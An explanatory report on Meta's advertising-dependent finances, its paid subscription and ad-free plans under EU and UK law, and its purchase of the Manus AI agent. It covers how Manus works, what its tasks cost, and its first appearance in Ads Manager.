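# Meta's paid subscriptions for Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and its plan to build them on Manus AI

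## How Meta made money before 2026, and what it already charged users for

Meta Platforms is the American company that owns Facebook, Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. More than 3.5 billion people use at least one of these apps on a given day, and nearly all of them pay nothing. In January 2026 Meta said it would test paid plans on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp, and that Manus, an AI agent it had just bought, would be part of them. (An AI agent is software in which a language model plans a task and carries it out in many steps, using tools such as a web browser.)

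Meta appeared to have little need for subscribers. Advertising brought in $196.2 billion of its $201.0 billion revenue in 2025, or 97.6%, according to the full-year results it published in January 2026 (Meta, 2026).

### How a free app earns money

A free social app makes money by selling its users' attention to advertisers. On Instagram, an advert appears every few posts as the user scrolls. The advertiser pays Meta either for showing the advert (an "impression") or for an action the user then takes, such as clicking on it, as Meta (2026) explained in its first-quarter report. Either way, advertising revenue equals the number of adverts shown times their average price. In 2025 Meta showed 12% more adverts than the year before, at an average price 9% higher, so its advertising revenue grew by 22% (1.12 × 1.09 ≈ 1.22).

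The number of adverts Meta shows depends on how many people use its apps, how long they stay and how closely it spaces the adverts. The price of an advert depends a good deal on how well Meta can predict who will buy what. For that it needs data about people from its own apps and from other companies' websites and apps, so a privacy law that limits the data also limits the price.

Meta also publishes its quarterly revenue per person, which is revenue from its "Family of Apps" (Facebook, Instagram, Messenger, WhatsApp and some smaller services, but not its headsets and glasses) divided by the number of people who use those apps daily. The four quarters of 2025 add up to about $57 per person, or $4.75 a month. This is a world average, and people in North America and Europe bring in more than people elsewhere.

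### Charging for extras and charging to remove adverts

A free app can get money from its users in two quite different ways, and reports on Meta's plans have not always distinguished between them.

A freemium product is free in its basic form and charges for extra features or extra use. Subscribers to a freemium social app normally still see adverts, so the company earns the fee on top of the advertising money. With an ad-free plan, the company gets the fee but loses the advertising money. If a user brings in $5 a month from adverts, selling them extra features for $4 a month raises the company's monthly revenue from that user to $9, while selling them an ad-free app for $4 a month reduces it to $4.

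The loss is probably larger than an average would suggest, because people who can afford a subscription are often the people advertisers most want to reach. A company that sells adverts as well as Meta does therefore has good reason to try freemium and little reason to offer an ad-free plan voluntarily. This fits Meta's record before 2026, when it introduced a paid badge on its own initiative but offered ad-free plans only where data protection law pushed it to.

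### The small line in the accounts

Meta reports subscriptions under "other revenue", a non-advertising line within the Family of Apps. Meta defines it as revenue from paid messaging on WhatsApp, Meta Verified (the paid badge) and "various other sources". In its annual report for 2024, Meta also listed the fees it collects from developers who use its payment system.

Meta (2025) reported in October that other revenue was $690 million in the third quarter of 2025, about 1.3% of its total revenue of $51.2 billion. Advertising brought in $50.1 billion. Other revenue rose to $801 million in the fourth quarter but was still about 1.3% of the total, because advertising had grown too.

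| Period | Advertising | Other revenue | Total revenue | Other revenue as share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $113.6bn | $0.81bn | $116.6bn | 0.7% |
| 2023 | $131.9bn | $1.06bn | $134.9bn | 0.8% |
| 2024 | $160.6bn | $1.72bn | $164.5bn | 1.0% |
| 2025 | $196.2bn | $2.58bn | $201.0bn | 1.3% |

The line more than tripled in three years, mostly because businesses paid Meta to send messages to their customers on WhatsApp, rather than because of subscriptions. Meta attributed the growth in 2024 "primarily" to those messages. The evidence for 2025 is a little weaker, because on Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2026) the finance chief, Susan Li, credited both WhatsApp messaging and Meta Verified without saying how much each contributed. She had named the same two causes on Meta's *Third Quarter 2025 Results Conference Call* (2025), when the line was up 59% from a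 year earlier.

Li said paid messaging on WhatsApp passed an annual run rate of $2 billion in the fourth quarter (a run rate scales the latest month or quarter up to a full year). That is roughly $500 million a quarter, well over half of the line's $801 million. WhatsApp messaging probably accounted for most of the line's growth too, though Meta's figures don't confirm this.

The same calculation gives a rough upper limit on the number of Meta Verified subscribers. It leaves about $300 million a quarter for Meta Verified and everything else combined. Even if all of that came from Meta Verified, at the $14.99 a month the plan cost in a phone app in the United States, it would amount to fewer than 7 million subscribers. Lower prices in other countries would allow for more subscribers, and more expensive business plans would mean fewer. Any number close to this is a tiny share of Meta's 3.5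 billion daily users.

### Meta Verified, and the rivals who got there first

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, announced Meta Verified in February 2023. Meta tried it first in Australia and New Zealand and brought it to the United States a month later, at $11.99 a month on the web and $14.99 in the iPhone and Android apps, where Apple and Google take a cut. Subscribers prove their identity with a government ID. They get the blue badge that Facebook and Instagram previously gave free to celebrities and other public figures, some protection against impersonators, and access to a person at Meta when something goes wrong with their account. Meta later added plans for businesses.

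Meta Verified offers little to an ordinary user who posts holiday photographs, and it doesn't make the app more fun or more useful to scroll through. Impersonation and lost accounts are serious problems for people who earn a living on Instagram, so they and businesses have the clearest reason to pay.

Other companies had already tested whether ordinary users would pay for that. Snap launched Snapchat+ in June 2022 at $3.99 a month in the United States, offering early access to features and small customisations such as new app icons. The messaging app Telegram began selling a Premium plan the same month. That November, Twitter (now X) started charging $8 a month for a plan that included a blue badge. Meta's badge looks a lot like a response to it.

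Snapchat+ is the most useful comparison, since it is a cheap freemium plan on a social app supported by adverts. By the third quarter of 2025 it had close to 17 million subscribers, or roughly 3.5% of Snapchat's approximately 477 million daily users. If Meta reached the same share of its own daily users at the same price of $3.99 a month, it would have some 125 million subscribers and earn about $6 billion a year from them. That is more than twice Meta's "other revenue" in 2025, and about 3% of its total revenue. The estimate is generous, because a far larger part of Meta's audience lives in countries where $3.99 is a lot of money. Still, it shows why a plan of this kind could be worth testing, even though Meta would remain mainly an advertising business.

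### Why Europeans could pay to remove adverts

The ad-free plans began instead as a response to the European Union's data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which requires a company to have a legal basis for using personal data. For a time Meta relied on "legitimate interests", roughly the argument that its own business needs justified the tracking behind its adverts. Under pressure from European regulators and courts, it switched to asking users for consent. Consent only counts if people can refuse it, so Meta had to offer an alternative to those who did, and it offered them an ad-free subscription.

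That plan began in November 2023. It covered both Facebook and Instagram for €9.99 a month, according to Social Media Today, and cost more in the phone apps. Users in the EU could either agree to personalised adverts or pay to see no adverts. Critics called the model "consent or pay" and argued that consent is not fully free when users have to pay to refuse.

Meta's defence rests on a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice from July 4, 2023. In *Why the Commission’s Decision Undermines the Goals of the DMA* (2025), Meta argued that the judgment allows even a dominant firm to obtain valid consent by offering a choice between a subscription and a free service with personalised adverts. But the judgment says that people who refuse consent must get an equivalent alternative "if necessary for an appropriate fee", and the words "if necessary" leave a lot of room for argument about whether Meta needs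 to charge at all.

A second law, the Digital Markets Act (DMA), then put extra duties on very large platforms, which it calls gatekeepers. According to SCL's *European Commission finds Meta in breach of the Digital Markets Act* (2025), a gatekeeper must ask before it combines a person's data from different services, and must offer anyone who refuses a less personalised but equivalent version. A paid service without adverts is hard to call equivalent to a free one with them. In November 2024 Meta cut the web price to €5.99 and added a free version with less personalised adverts. The European Commission, which enforces the DMA, still fined Meta €200 million in April 2025 over the original two-way choice.

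The fine equalled only about ten hours of Meta's revenue that year, and the larger threat was to its advertising. In July 2025 the Commission told Meta that the revised model still needed work, a step that could lead to periodic fines, according to Bloomberg's *Meta Faces New EU Tech Antitrust Clash After €200 Million Fine* (2025). That October Meta warned investors that further changes could significantly harm its European revenue, possibly within the quarter.

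Meta and the European Commission came to terms in December 2025, at least for a while. Meta promised to let EU users choose, from January 2026, between fully personalised adverts and a version that uses less of their data, both free. The Commission's *Meta commits to give EU users choice on personalised ads* (2025) describes this as the first time Meta's social networks had offered such a choice. Meta had already been offering less personalised adverts for a year, so the Commission evidently did not count the earlier version. The Commission also only "acknowledges" the promise, which falls short of declaring it lawful.

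The dispute was still open in the spring of 2026. On Meta's *Fourth Quarter 2025 Results Follow Up Call* (2026), Li said that the company would continue its appeal against the Commission's decision, and that regulators or courts might still ask for more changes. In March, BEUC said in *Meta's latest consent-for-ads model still unlawful according to consumer groups’ analysis* (2026) that the new version breached the DMA, the GDPR and the EU's law on unfair commercial practices. BEUC is a campaigning federation of European consumer groups, and its reading is not legally binding. In the analysis, BEUC (2026) argued that Meta collects too much data for anyone to give informed consent, and that the wording and design of the screens still steer people towards consenting. In its first-quarter report, Meta said it was "engaging with regulators on our consent model".

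Meta met less resistance in Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR but no DMA. In September 2025 it announced an ad-free subscription for British users at £2.99 a month on the web and £3.99 in the phone apps. The Information Commissioner's Office, the British data protection regulator, welcomed the plan. British users could only consent or pay, the same choice for which the Commission had fined Meta five months earlier. The price was much lower than the one Europeans were first offered.

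### Why AI features are harder to give away

None of these plans costs Meta much to deliver. A badge requires an identity check, and human support is the expensive part. An extra hour of scrolling is also cheap, because once someone has uploaded a video, Meta can send copies of the same file to millions of people. Choosing which video to show takes a large and growing amount of computing power. In the last quarter of 2025, Meta doubled the number of graphics chips it used to train one of the AI models that rank its adverts. But someone who scrolls for an extra hour also sees an extra hour of adverts, and the revenue from those adverts covers the added cost.

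With AI assistants, by contrast, each additional request costs the company money, which economists call a marginal cost. A language model writes each answer afresh, one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and each token takes a full pass through the model. As a rule of thumb, a pass needs two arithmetic operations for every parameter it uses. Parameters are the adjustable numbers that make up the model. If a model uses 100 billion of them in each pass, a 500-token answer takes about 100 trillion operations. An agent that works through 40 steps of that length takes 40 times as many, not counting the operations needed to read web pages and reread its own earlier steps.

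Small costs per user add up at Meta's size. Zuckerberg said on the third-quarter call that more than a billion people a month were using Meta AI, the company's free assistant, by October 2025. If each of them cost Meta one cent a day (an invented figure, since the company discusses its computing costs only in bulk), the bill would be $3.65 billion a year, more than Meta's "other revenue" in 2025. The true figure can't be worked out from Meta's capital expenditure, which was $72.2 billion that year and covers data centres and other long-lived assets, because much of that equipment serves the feeds and adverts.

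A flat monthly fee only partly helps, because some people use AI far more than others. If an agent task costs 20 cents to run and a subscription costs $10 a month, the company keeps $9 from a subscriber who runs five tasks a month but spends $60 a month on one who runs ten a day. Companies usually handle this with a usage allowance, the amount of AI use a plan includes before the subscriber has to wait or pay more. Manus was already selling its agent this way when Meta bought it.

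## What Manus does, how it charged for it, and why Meta bought it

Manus is a general-purpose AI agent that the company Butterfly Effect launched on March 6, 2025. A user describes a job, such as screening résumés or planning a trip, in ordinary language, and Manus works on it on its own for a few minutes to more than an hour. It then returns finished work, such as a report, a set of slides or a working website.

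Xiao Hong founded Butterfly Effect in China in 2022. Its first product, Monica, was a browser extension that let people use several companies' language models in one place. ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, reportedly offered about $30 million for the company in 2024, and Xiao declined. That October the company began building Manus, with Ji Yichao as chief scientist and Zhang Tao in charge of the product. The company now also publishes under the name Manus.

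### How Manus carries out a task

In spring 2025, a tester writing for the United Nations University asked Manus for a critical analysis of Llama 4, a family of language models that Meta had just released, including whether Meta's evaluation results were trustworthy and why one of the models, Behemoth, existed only in a blog post. Within seconds, Manus opened a browser and began searching research papers, developer forums and news articles, updating an on-screen to-do list as it worked. The tester left and returned about fifteen minutes later to find a detailed report.

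Manus first sends a request like this to a planner agent, which breaks it into smaller jobs for "executor" agents to carry out, according to Tizkova's *How Manus Uses E2B to Provide Agents With Virtual Computers*, a case study from the firm that supplies the virtual computers. The user deals only with an executor. Ji explained in The Decoder's *Chinese AI agent Manus uses Claude Sonnet and open-source technology* (2025) that the executor has no access to the planner's details, which reduces the amount of text it must process. *From Mind to Machine* (2025), an outside overview, also describes a verification agent that checks the results and can send the work back for replanning. That may be right, but Butterfly Effect published no technical paper at launch, and Ji's description doesn't mention a verifier.

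For each task, Manus gives the executor a "sandbox", a virtual machine in a data centre with its own files, browser and internet connection. According to Manus, the agent has full control of this machine and could even wipe its disk, but any damage stays inside it. Butterfly Effect first tried containers, a lighter way to isolate programs, but Tizkova reports that they took 10 to 20 seconds to start and lacked the functions of a full operating system. The virtual machines start in about 0.15 seconds. In heise online's series of tests, reported in *The Chinese AI agent Manus brings web search*, the agent installed the software its code needed and tested the code itself.

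Manus works in a loop, which Ji (2025) described in *Context Engineering for AI Agents*. At each step, the model receives its context, which consists of its instructions, the user's request and a record of the steps so far. It chooses one action, such as opening a web page or running a command. The sandbox carries out the action and returns an observation, such as the text of the page or an error message. Manus adds both to the end of the context, and the model chooses again. In the Llama 4 task, for example, one step might have opened a forum thread and the next might have searched for the test scores that people there were arguing about. Ji put the average at around 50 actions per task.

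Fifty web pages would soon overwhelm the model. Many models in 2025 could accept 128,000 tokens or more, but their work got worse before they reached the limit. In an October 2025 webinar, recorded in yuntaozhang999's *Transcribed Webinar on Context Engineering By YiChao (Peak) Ji From Manus*, Ji said that even models that accept a million tokens start to get worse at roughly 128,000 to 200,000, slowing down and repeating themselves.

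Manus gets around this by using files as memory. Once the text of a report is in a file, Manus can cut it from the context and leave only the file's name. For a web page, it can keep just the address. The model can open the source again if it needs the text later. Ji calls this compaction, and nothing is lost as long as the source still exists. If the compacted record gets too long, Manus summarizes it. This loses detail, so Manus may save the full record to a file first. It also keeps the most recent actions in full, because otherwise the model tends to copy the shortened format and produce incomplete actions.

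A model forty steps into a job can also drift from what the user asked for. The to-do list on the UNU tester's screen is partly meant to prevent this. Manus rewrites the list as it completes items, which puts the goals back at the end of the context, where they have more influence on the next action. Ji also leaves failed actions in the record, because the model is then less likely to repeat them. His post includes no measurements of these effects. He drew the lessons from building the product, whose framework his team had rebuilt four times by July 2025.

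When the loop ends, the user gets the files or a link. In one launch example, Manus turned an analysis of Tesla's stock into an interactive dashboard and published it at a public web address. The sandbox then goes to sleep. Manus may delete it after 7 days of inactivity for free users, or 21 for Pro subscribers, but restores the main files if the user reopens the task.

### Other companies' models

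Butterfly Effect built Manus around language models that other companies had trained. Ji told users that at launch Manus ran on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from the American company Anthropic, and on several versions of Alibaba's Qwen models that his team had tuned. By the end of that month, it was using Claude 3.7 for every task, according to Geekflare.

Ji chose to build Manus on other companies' models after training his own from scratch at his previous startup. Each round of training and evaluation there took a week or two, and then OpenAI's GPT-3 made his models irrelevant "overnight". With Manus, his team worked instead on what the model receives at each step, which he calls context engineering. They could ship an improvement in hours, and Manus could switch to a better model whenever another company released one.

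TechNode (2025) reported that Butterfly Effect sold Manus only outside China because the agent relied on American models. Butterfly Effect also had to pay for Claude by the token, and an agent uses a great many tokens. The model rereads the whole context at every step but writes only a short instruction, so Manus took in about 100 tokens for every one it produced.

Caching makes this affordable. If the context begins the same way as last time, the provider can reuse its earlier calculations and charge less. Ji gave Claude Sonnet's price as $3 per million new input tokens and $0.30 per million cached ones. A change near the beginning makes everything after it count as new, so even including the time to the second in the opening instructions eliminates the saving. Manus avoids adding or removing tools in the middle of a task partly because tool descriptions usually sit near the front.

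### The GAIA scores and the first reviews

At launch, Butterfly Effect advertised Manus with its results on GAIA, a set of questions for AI assistants that researchers at Meta, Hugging Face and elsewhere had published in 2023. Each question has a short answer that is easy to check but takes several steps to find, such as locating a document and then doing a calculation with a number in it. The launch chart compared Manus with Deep Research, OpenAI's research agent:

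| GAIA level | Manus | OpenAI Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (easiest) | 86.5% | 74.3% |
| 2 | 70.1% | 69.1% |
| 3 (hardest) | 57.7% | 47.6% |

The Decoder pointed out that the chart's axis started at 30%, which made the lead look bigger than it was. At level 2 the lead was one percentage point, which is two or three questions at most. The Decoder also thought the results were hard to verify because Butterfly Effect had disclosed so little about how Manus worked.

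The leading models of late 2026 have largely solved many of the tests that were hard for agents in early 2025, so GAIA scores now give little help in choosing between these models.

Early users were divided. Fortune (2025) quoted Derya Unutmaz, a professor of immunology who praised the quality of the results but found Manus slower than Deep Research. Other users complained that it crashed before finishing or got facts wrong. Yiran Chen, an engineering professor at Duke University, called it "a half-finished product". Zhang said the company had set up its infrastructure only for demonstrations, and that the product was still in its infancy.

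### What a task cost

Butterfly Effect started charging within a month, while Manus was still in beta. PYMNTS's *AI Agent Developer Manus Adds Mobile App and Subscription Plans* gives the first prices as $39 a month for 3,900 credits and $199 a month for 19,900. The $199 plan cost about the same as ChatGPT Pro, pricing that Bloomberg Law's *China’s Manus Turns Its AI Agent Into a $39 Subscription* (2025) called aggressive for a product in testing. Wiggers's *Agentic AI platform Manus launches a paid plan for teams* (2025) reported that a team plan followed in May at $39 per person, with a minimum of five people. A credit cost about one cent on all of these plans.

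Manus sets usage allowances in credits. A task uses credits for the tokens the language models process, time on the virtual machine, and any outside data services the agent calls on, such as a financial database. Manus' *What are credits?* lists three sample tasks and the credits each one used. One is a chart that plots basketball players' photographs by points scored and shots attempted. The chart had delighted the engineers on launch day, according to Manus' *The First Annual Letter*.

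By late 2026 the price of a credit had halved. Manus now sells 4,000 credits for $20 a month and 8,000 for $40, and TrustRadius' *Manus AI Pricing Plan Options* also lists 40,000 for $200. The table shows what the sample tasks cost at the old and new prices, assuming they still use the same number of credits.

| Task | Time | Credits | Cost at the 2025 launch price | Cost at the late 2026 price |
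|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chart of basketball players | 15 minutes | 200 | $2.00 | $1.00 |
| Wedding invitation web page | 25 minutes | 360 | $3.60 | $1.80 |
| Web app for daily sky events | 80 minutes | 900 | $9.00 | $4.50 |

All three tasks used between 11 and 15 credits a minute. At that rate, the original $39 plan bought roughly five hours of work a month.

Whether this is expensive depends on what the work is for. Butterfly Effect told Tizkova about a social media consultant who used Manus to write year-long strategies for clients. Each ran to more than 50 pages, cost $6 or $7 to produce and sold for thousands of dollars. The anecdote is supplier marketing, but the arithmetic is believable. Someone who wants help planning a holiday would see the price very differently. One reviewer in G2's *Manus AI agent Pricing Overview* called Manus "super expensive".

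### Why the bill was hard to predict

A subscriber on the $39 plan who built four apps like the one in the table would use 3,600 of the 3,900 credits, leaving enough for one chart. But if the fourth app had a stubborn bug and took 1,300 credits instead of 900, the subscriber would run out before finishing it and have to buy more credits, move to a higher plan or wait for the next month.

The loop makes this kind of overrun likely. Nobody knows at the start how many steps a task will need, since that depends on what the agent finds. The model also rereads a growing record at every step, so doubling the number of steps more than doubles the cost.

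As a rough illustration, if each step adds 1,000 tokens to the context (an invented figure), the model reads 1,000 tokens at step 1 and 50,000 at step 50, or about 1.3 million over the whole task. In general, *n* steps require reading 1,000 × *n*(*n* + 1)/2 tokens. At the Claude Sonnet prices that Ji gave, and with perfect caching, 50 steps would cost $0.52 and 100 steps would cost $1.79, about three and a half times as much. Without caching, 50 steps would cost $3.83. These figures exclude the model's output and the virtual machine, and ignore compaction, which stops the context from growing indefinitely in long tasks.

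The invented figure is at least the right order of magnitude. Manus said in December 2025 that it had processed more than 147 trillion tokens since launch and created more than 80 million virtual computers, or about 1.8 million tokens per computer.

On a help page about checking a task's price in advance, Manus recommends splitting a complex job into smaller tasks, because a longer context costs more to process. In the calculation above, two 50-step tasks would cost $1.04 together, compared with $1.79 for one 100-step task.

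Manus also says on the help page that it cannot predict what a task will cost, and that customers should treat any estimate from the agent as a hallucination. Yet elsewhere in its documentation, Manus promises an estimate on the dashboard before a task begins.

Some of the billing rules add to the uncertainty. According to Manus' *What are the rules for credits consumption?*, unused monthly credits expire. Manus deducts the credits for each action only when the next one starts, so a balance can fall below zero. It refunds credits when a task fails because of a technical fault on its side, but apparently not when a report is complete but wrong. G2 reviewers also complain of "wasted credits".

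### From invitation codes to a $125 million run rate

Manus still grew quickly. It launched by invitation only, and people resold the codes online. TechNode reported prices above 10,000 yuan (about $1,400), while *AI Agent Startup Manus Reports Nearly $100 Million Run Rate* (zhangxinyue, 2025) put the highest at 100,000 yuan.

Butterfly Effect then raised about $75 million in a round led by the American investment firm Benchmark, at a valuation near $500 million. In its December post, Manus said the round came before the launch, but The Wire China and other outlets date it to April 2025, a month after the launch. The US Treasury looked into the investment because of the company's Chinese roots, and by that summer the company had moved its headquarters to Singapore.

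On August 20, 2025, Ji announced a revenue run rate of $90 million. He and Xiao said this figure did not treat annual prepayments as a single month's revenue. A customer who pays $240 in advance for a year is worth $20 a month, but counting the whole payment in the month it arrives and multiplying by twelve makes that customer appear to be worth $2,880 a year. Xiao said that calculating the run rate incorrectly could have put it above $120 million.

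On December 17 the company reported that subscriptions alone had passed $100 million a year. With usage-based fees and other income, the total run rate was more than $125 million. (Some reports of the purchase, including Neowin's *Meta acquires Manus AI, plans to integrate agents while keeping service independent* (2025), gave $125 million as the revenue for 2025. The true figure must have been lower, because Manus started the year with no revenue at all.)

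The company also said it had grown by more than 20% a month since releasing Manus 1.5 in mid-October. Two months of 20% growth multiply revenue by 1.44, so a run rate of $125 million in December implies about $87 million in October, slightly less than in August. If the figures are comparable, Manus hardly grew between August and October, then began growing quickly again after the release.

The December post didn't mention costs. At Claude Sonnet's list price, the 147 trillion tokens would have cost Butterfly Effect about $44 million if all of them were cached and $441 million if none were. Its real costs depended on discounts and on how much of the work went to cheaper models, but the range shows why Ji cared so much about caching. The same sales could have produced a healthy margin or a large loss, depending on how well caching worked.

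### The purchase

Meta announced on December 29, 2025, that it was buying Manus, but did not disclose the price. Bloomberg Government's *Meta to Buy Manus, an AI Startup With Chinese Roots* (2025) reported that the price was more than $2 billion and that the two sides had struck the deal in about ten days. The Decoder's *Meta pays $3 billion for Manus AI* (2025) cited *Wall Street Journal* figures of $2.5 billion for the company and another $500 million to persuade its employees to stay. The reports may differ partly because not all of them include the retention money. That money would average almost $5 million for each of the 105 people Manus employed that month.

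If Meta paid $2 billion, the price was 16 times the run rate of $125 million. At $2.5 billion the multiple was 20, and with the retention money it was 24. Even $2 billion was four times the company's valuation in Benchmark's April round. But Butterfly Effect was reportedly looking for new investors at a valuation of about $2 billion when Meta approached it, so Meta probably didn't pay far more than others would have.

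Whether $2 billion was a high price depends on which growth rate one assumes. If Manus had kept growing at 20% a month for another year, its run rate would have reached about $1.1 billion, and the price would have been less than twice that. At its average pace since August, about 9% a month, its run rate would have reached about $335 million, and the price would have been about six times that. Meta could afford to be wrong, since $2 billion was less than four days of its 2025 revenue.

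Meta said it would keep selling Manus as a separate service and build the technology into its own products, including Meta AI. Manus said it would continue to sell subscriptions through its own app and website and would stay in Singapore. Xiao, who remained chief executive, said the deal would not change "how Manus works or how decisions are made". Meta also said that Manus would have no Chinese owners once the deal closed and would end its services and operations in China.

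### What Meta got for its money

Meta had spent 2025 reorganising its AI work, with few results. Constellation Research's *Meta hopes to accelerate its AI agent plans with Manus acquisition* (2025) described the deal as an attempt to get "a rare win" in AI, and raised the question of whether Meta would let Manus operate freely or slow it down. The acquisition gave Meta a working agent that the public had already used for ten months.

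Meta also got the people who had built Manus. Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, praised them for "exploring the capability overhang of today's models to scaffold powerful agents". The capability overhang is the gap between what a model could do and what existing products get out of it. The scaffold is everything around the model, including the planner, the files and the to-do list. This expertise suited Meta, whose own models were behind the best, because it could improve its products with better scaffolding while it worked on better models.

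But Meta did not get a leading language model. Manus had been running on Claude, so every new customer would increase what Meta paid Anthropic, a competitor, until Meta could replace the model. Ji had designed Manus so that the underlying model could be changed, which must have made it more attractive to Meta, but a weaker model might not do the work as well.

Manus' paying customers were valuable as evidence that people would pay $20 or more a month for AI, since Meta had little experience of selling to consumers. Most of Manus' revenue came from subscriptions, according to SiliconANGLE (2025), but its subscribers were few by Meta's standards. Subscription revenue of $100 million a year corresponds to about 420,000 subscribers at $20 a month, or about 210,000 at $39. Manus said it had millions of users, so most of them must have been using it free. Manus' entire run rate was about 5% of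 Meta's "other revenue" in 2025.

Manus said it hoped to eventually bring its subscription to the "billions of people on Meta's platforms". Giving them the agent for free would have been expensive. If each of Meta AI's billion monthly users ran one task a month, at 1.8 million tokens a task, the tokens would cost about $6.5 billion a year, even at Claude Sonnet's price for cached tokens. Meta could have reduced that cost by running its own models.

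## The January 2026 announcement, and the first uses of Manus in Meta's products

On January 26, 2026, four weeks after it announced the Manus purchase, Meta told the news site TechCrunch that it would test paid subscriptions on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp "in the coming months". Ananthu C U (2026) reported in *Meta to test paid subscriptions with AI features across Instagram, Facebook* that subscribers would get exclusive features, more control over how they share and connect with people, and more use of Meta's AI tools.

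Each app would have its own set of paid features, and its basic version would stay free. Meta gave no prices. Storyboard18 reported that the company had not committed to a single approach and would try different features and bundles. Forrester, a research firm, asked whether Meta's users wanted to pay at all.

Meta said the new plans would be separate from Meta Verified. It wanted to use what it had learned from selling the badge to creators and businesses to design plans for everyday users as well.

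Meta's promise to keep the core of each app free was loose, because Meta decides what belongs to the core. BBC's *Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp to trial premium subscription* reported that Facebook told some users in Britain and the United States in 2025 that they could share only a certain number of links in their posts without a subscription. Meta called this "a limited test". Most people would probably consider posting a link a basic use of Facebook.

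### What a developer had already found in Instagram's code

Much of the detail in reports of the announcement came from Alessandro Paluzzi, a mobile developer who looks for unreleased features in social media apps. Companies often ship the code for a new feature, switched off, weeks or months before launch. Anyone who can unpack the app can read the text the feature will display.

Paluzzi posted his findings on X by January 23, three days before Meta confirmed anything. Gutelle (2026) reports in *Instagram’s rumored paid tier would let subscribers see who doesn’t follow them* that Paluzzi had found a line in Instagram's code about a paid subscription with unlimited audience lists, which let a user share Stories with chosen groups. He later reported that subscribers could also see which of the people they follow don't follow them back, and view a Story without the poster knowing.

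Code of this kind shows what a company is working on, but the company may still change or drop it. Paluzzi's findings proved fairly accurate. The paid plan Instagram began testing in March included unlimited audience lists and anonymous Story viewing, according to Bloomberg's *Instagram Testing New Premium Subscription Offering* (2026).

There was already demand for some of these features. Gutelle pointed out that people were using outside services such as Followers Tracker and Unfolks to see who didn't follow them back, and that Instagram could take over that business. Anonymous viewing is a stranger thing to sell, because it takes something away from people who don't pay. Someone who posts a Story can normally see everyone who has watched it, but subscribers who watch anonymously don't appear on that list.

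Ananthu C U reported that observers had also spotted Meta testing a shortcut to Manus inside Instagram. This was the only concrete hint of how ordinary Instagram users might reach the agent. Meta's confirmed plans didn't include the shortcut, and there is no sign that it launched.

### Charging for Vibes

Meta was more specific about Vibes, its feed of short AI-generated videos with a tool for making them. Vibes had been free since Meta introduced it in the Meta AI app in September 2025. Meta now planned a freemium version, in which people could make some videos free and subscribe to make more each month. It didn't say how many videos would be free.

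The limit applied to making videos, which costs much more than showing them. Someone who makes ten videos to get one worth sharing has run the model ten times.

On Meta's fourth-quarter earnings call, on January 28, Susan Li said that the number of people generating images or video in Meta AI each day had tripled in a year, and that Meta was short of computing capacity and would probably remain so through much of 2026. A cap on free videos would therefore have helped Meta even if nobody paid to exceed it. The paid AI plans that Meta later developed also included monthly allowances for making images and video.

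### Two plans for Manus

As in December, Meta planned to build Manus into its own products and to keep selling it separately to businesses. The second part required little from Meta, since Manus was already selling to businesses.

Ananthu C U wrote that Meta would scale Manus as part of its paid offerings, and the BBC reported that Meta aimed to use Manus in its subscription plans. Neither said which app would get the agent, what it would do there or how many tasks a subscriber could run.

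The high price of agent tasks made this product difficult to design. At Manus' launch price, the 15-minute basketball chart described earlier cost $2 in credits. A plan priced like Snapchat+, at $3.99 a month, would have covered about two such charts. Meta could have offered more, because its costs would have been lower than Manus' retail prices and because it hoped to run its own models eventually. Even so, it would have had to limit subscribers to a small allowance or charge far more than most social media add-ons cost.

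There was also a risk that Meta might not be able to keep Manus, because Chinese authorities were already examining the purchase.

### What Zuckerberg and Li told investors

On the earnings call two days after the announcement, neither Mark Zuckerberg nor Li mentioned the tests on Instagram, Facebook and WhatsApp. Zuckerberg talked about subscriptions mainly as a way to make money from Meta AI. He said that once the assistant was large and capable enough, there would be opportunities "both in terms of subscriptions and advertising".

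He was more enthusiastic about agents. "We're starting to see agents really work," he told investors, and he argued that much of an agent's value comes from the context available to it. Meta has data on a person's history, interests and relationships. If someone asked for help planning a birthday dinner, an agent with access to that data might already have the guests' names and preferences, which the user would have to give Manus on its own website. This was the strongest argument for building an agent into Meta's apps, although doing so also meant giving the agent a great deal of personal data.

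Neither Zuckerberg nor Li mentioned the Manus purchase in their opening remarks, which Zuckerberg noticed while answering a question. He then described Manus as a tool that "a significant number of businesses" already paid for, and said Meta would integrate that kind of tool into the software companies use to manage their adverts and accounts. He didn't mention consumers using Manus.

Meta had a financial reason to start with advertisers. If Manus led them to spend even slightly more, it could earn Meta more than Manus' own subscriptions did. A 0.1% increase in Meta's 2025 advertising revenue would be worth about $196 million a year, which is more than Manus' run rate when Meta bought it.

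Justin Post, an analyst at Bank of America, asked whether Meta could expand beyond adverts into businesses such as subscriptions. Zuckerberg said Meta was working on it, but that adverts would be "by far, the most important driver of growth" for the next couple of years. He said new businesses would take time to matter next to advertising, even if they grew very quickly. Li gave no forecast for subscription revenue.

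Li also said on the call that Meta had begun testing its own AI business assistant with advertisers in the last quarter of 2025. The assistant helped with campaigns and account problems, and Meta planned to give it a memory of each business's goals. Meta was therefore developing an assistant for some of the same customers it wanted Manus to serve.

Zuckerberg also said Meta needed its own leading model because he expected that other companies would not always offer their most advanced models through an API, the connection that lets outside software use a model. Manus depended on this kind of access to models like Claude.

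### A link in Ads Manager

Manus first appeared in a Meta product in February, in Ads Manager, the software businesses use to set up and track adverts on Facebook and Instagram. PPC Land (2026), a trade publication, traced the first screenshot of Manus in the Ads Manager menus to February 10. A week later, Search Engine Land's *Meta adds Manus AI tools into Ads Manager* reported that all advertisers could find Manus in the Tools menu and that some were also getting pop-ups encouraging them to try it.

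When Jon Loomer, who writes about Meta's adverts for a living, clicked "Try it now", Ads Manager sent him to Manus' own website, where he had to log in and found a paid product with a 7-day trial. In *Manus AI Ads Manager Integration (Plus 7 Updates)*, he called the menu entry "little more than an ad promoting a Meta-owned product". PPC Land also found that the shortcut led to a Manus web page, with tracking codes that identified visitors as coming from Ads Manager.

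Loomer had seen other reports of a real integration, and some advertisers seemed to have one. Austen Allred, who had struggled with Meta's advertising API for six months, was delighted with how well Manus handled Meta's adverts. Another user replied that Manus did nothing the API couldn't already do. John Goldman, who had tried it for a couple of days, wrote that Manus inferred people were phoning his business from an advert with no phone number.

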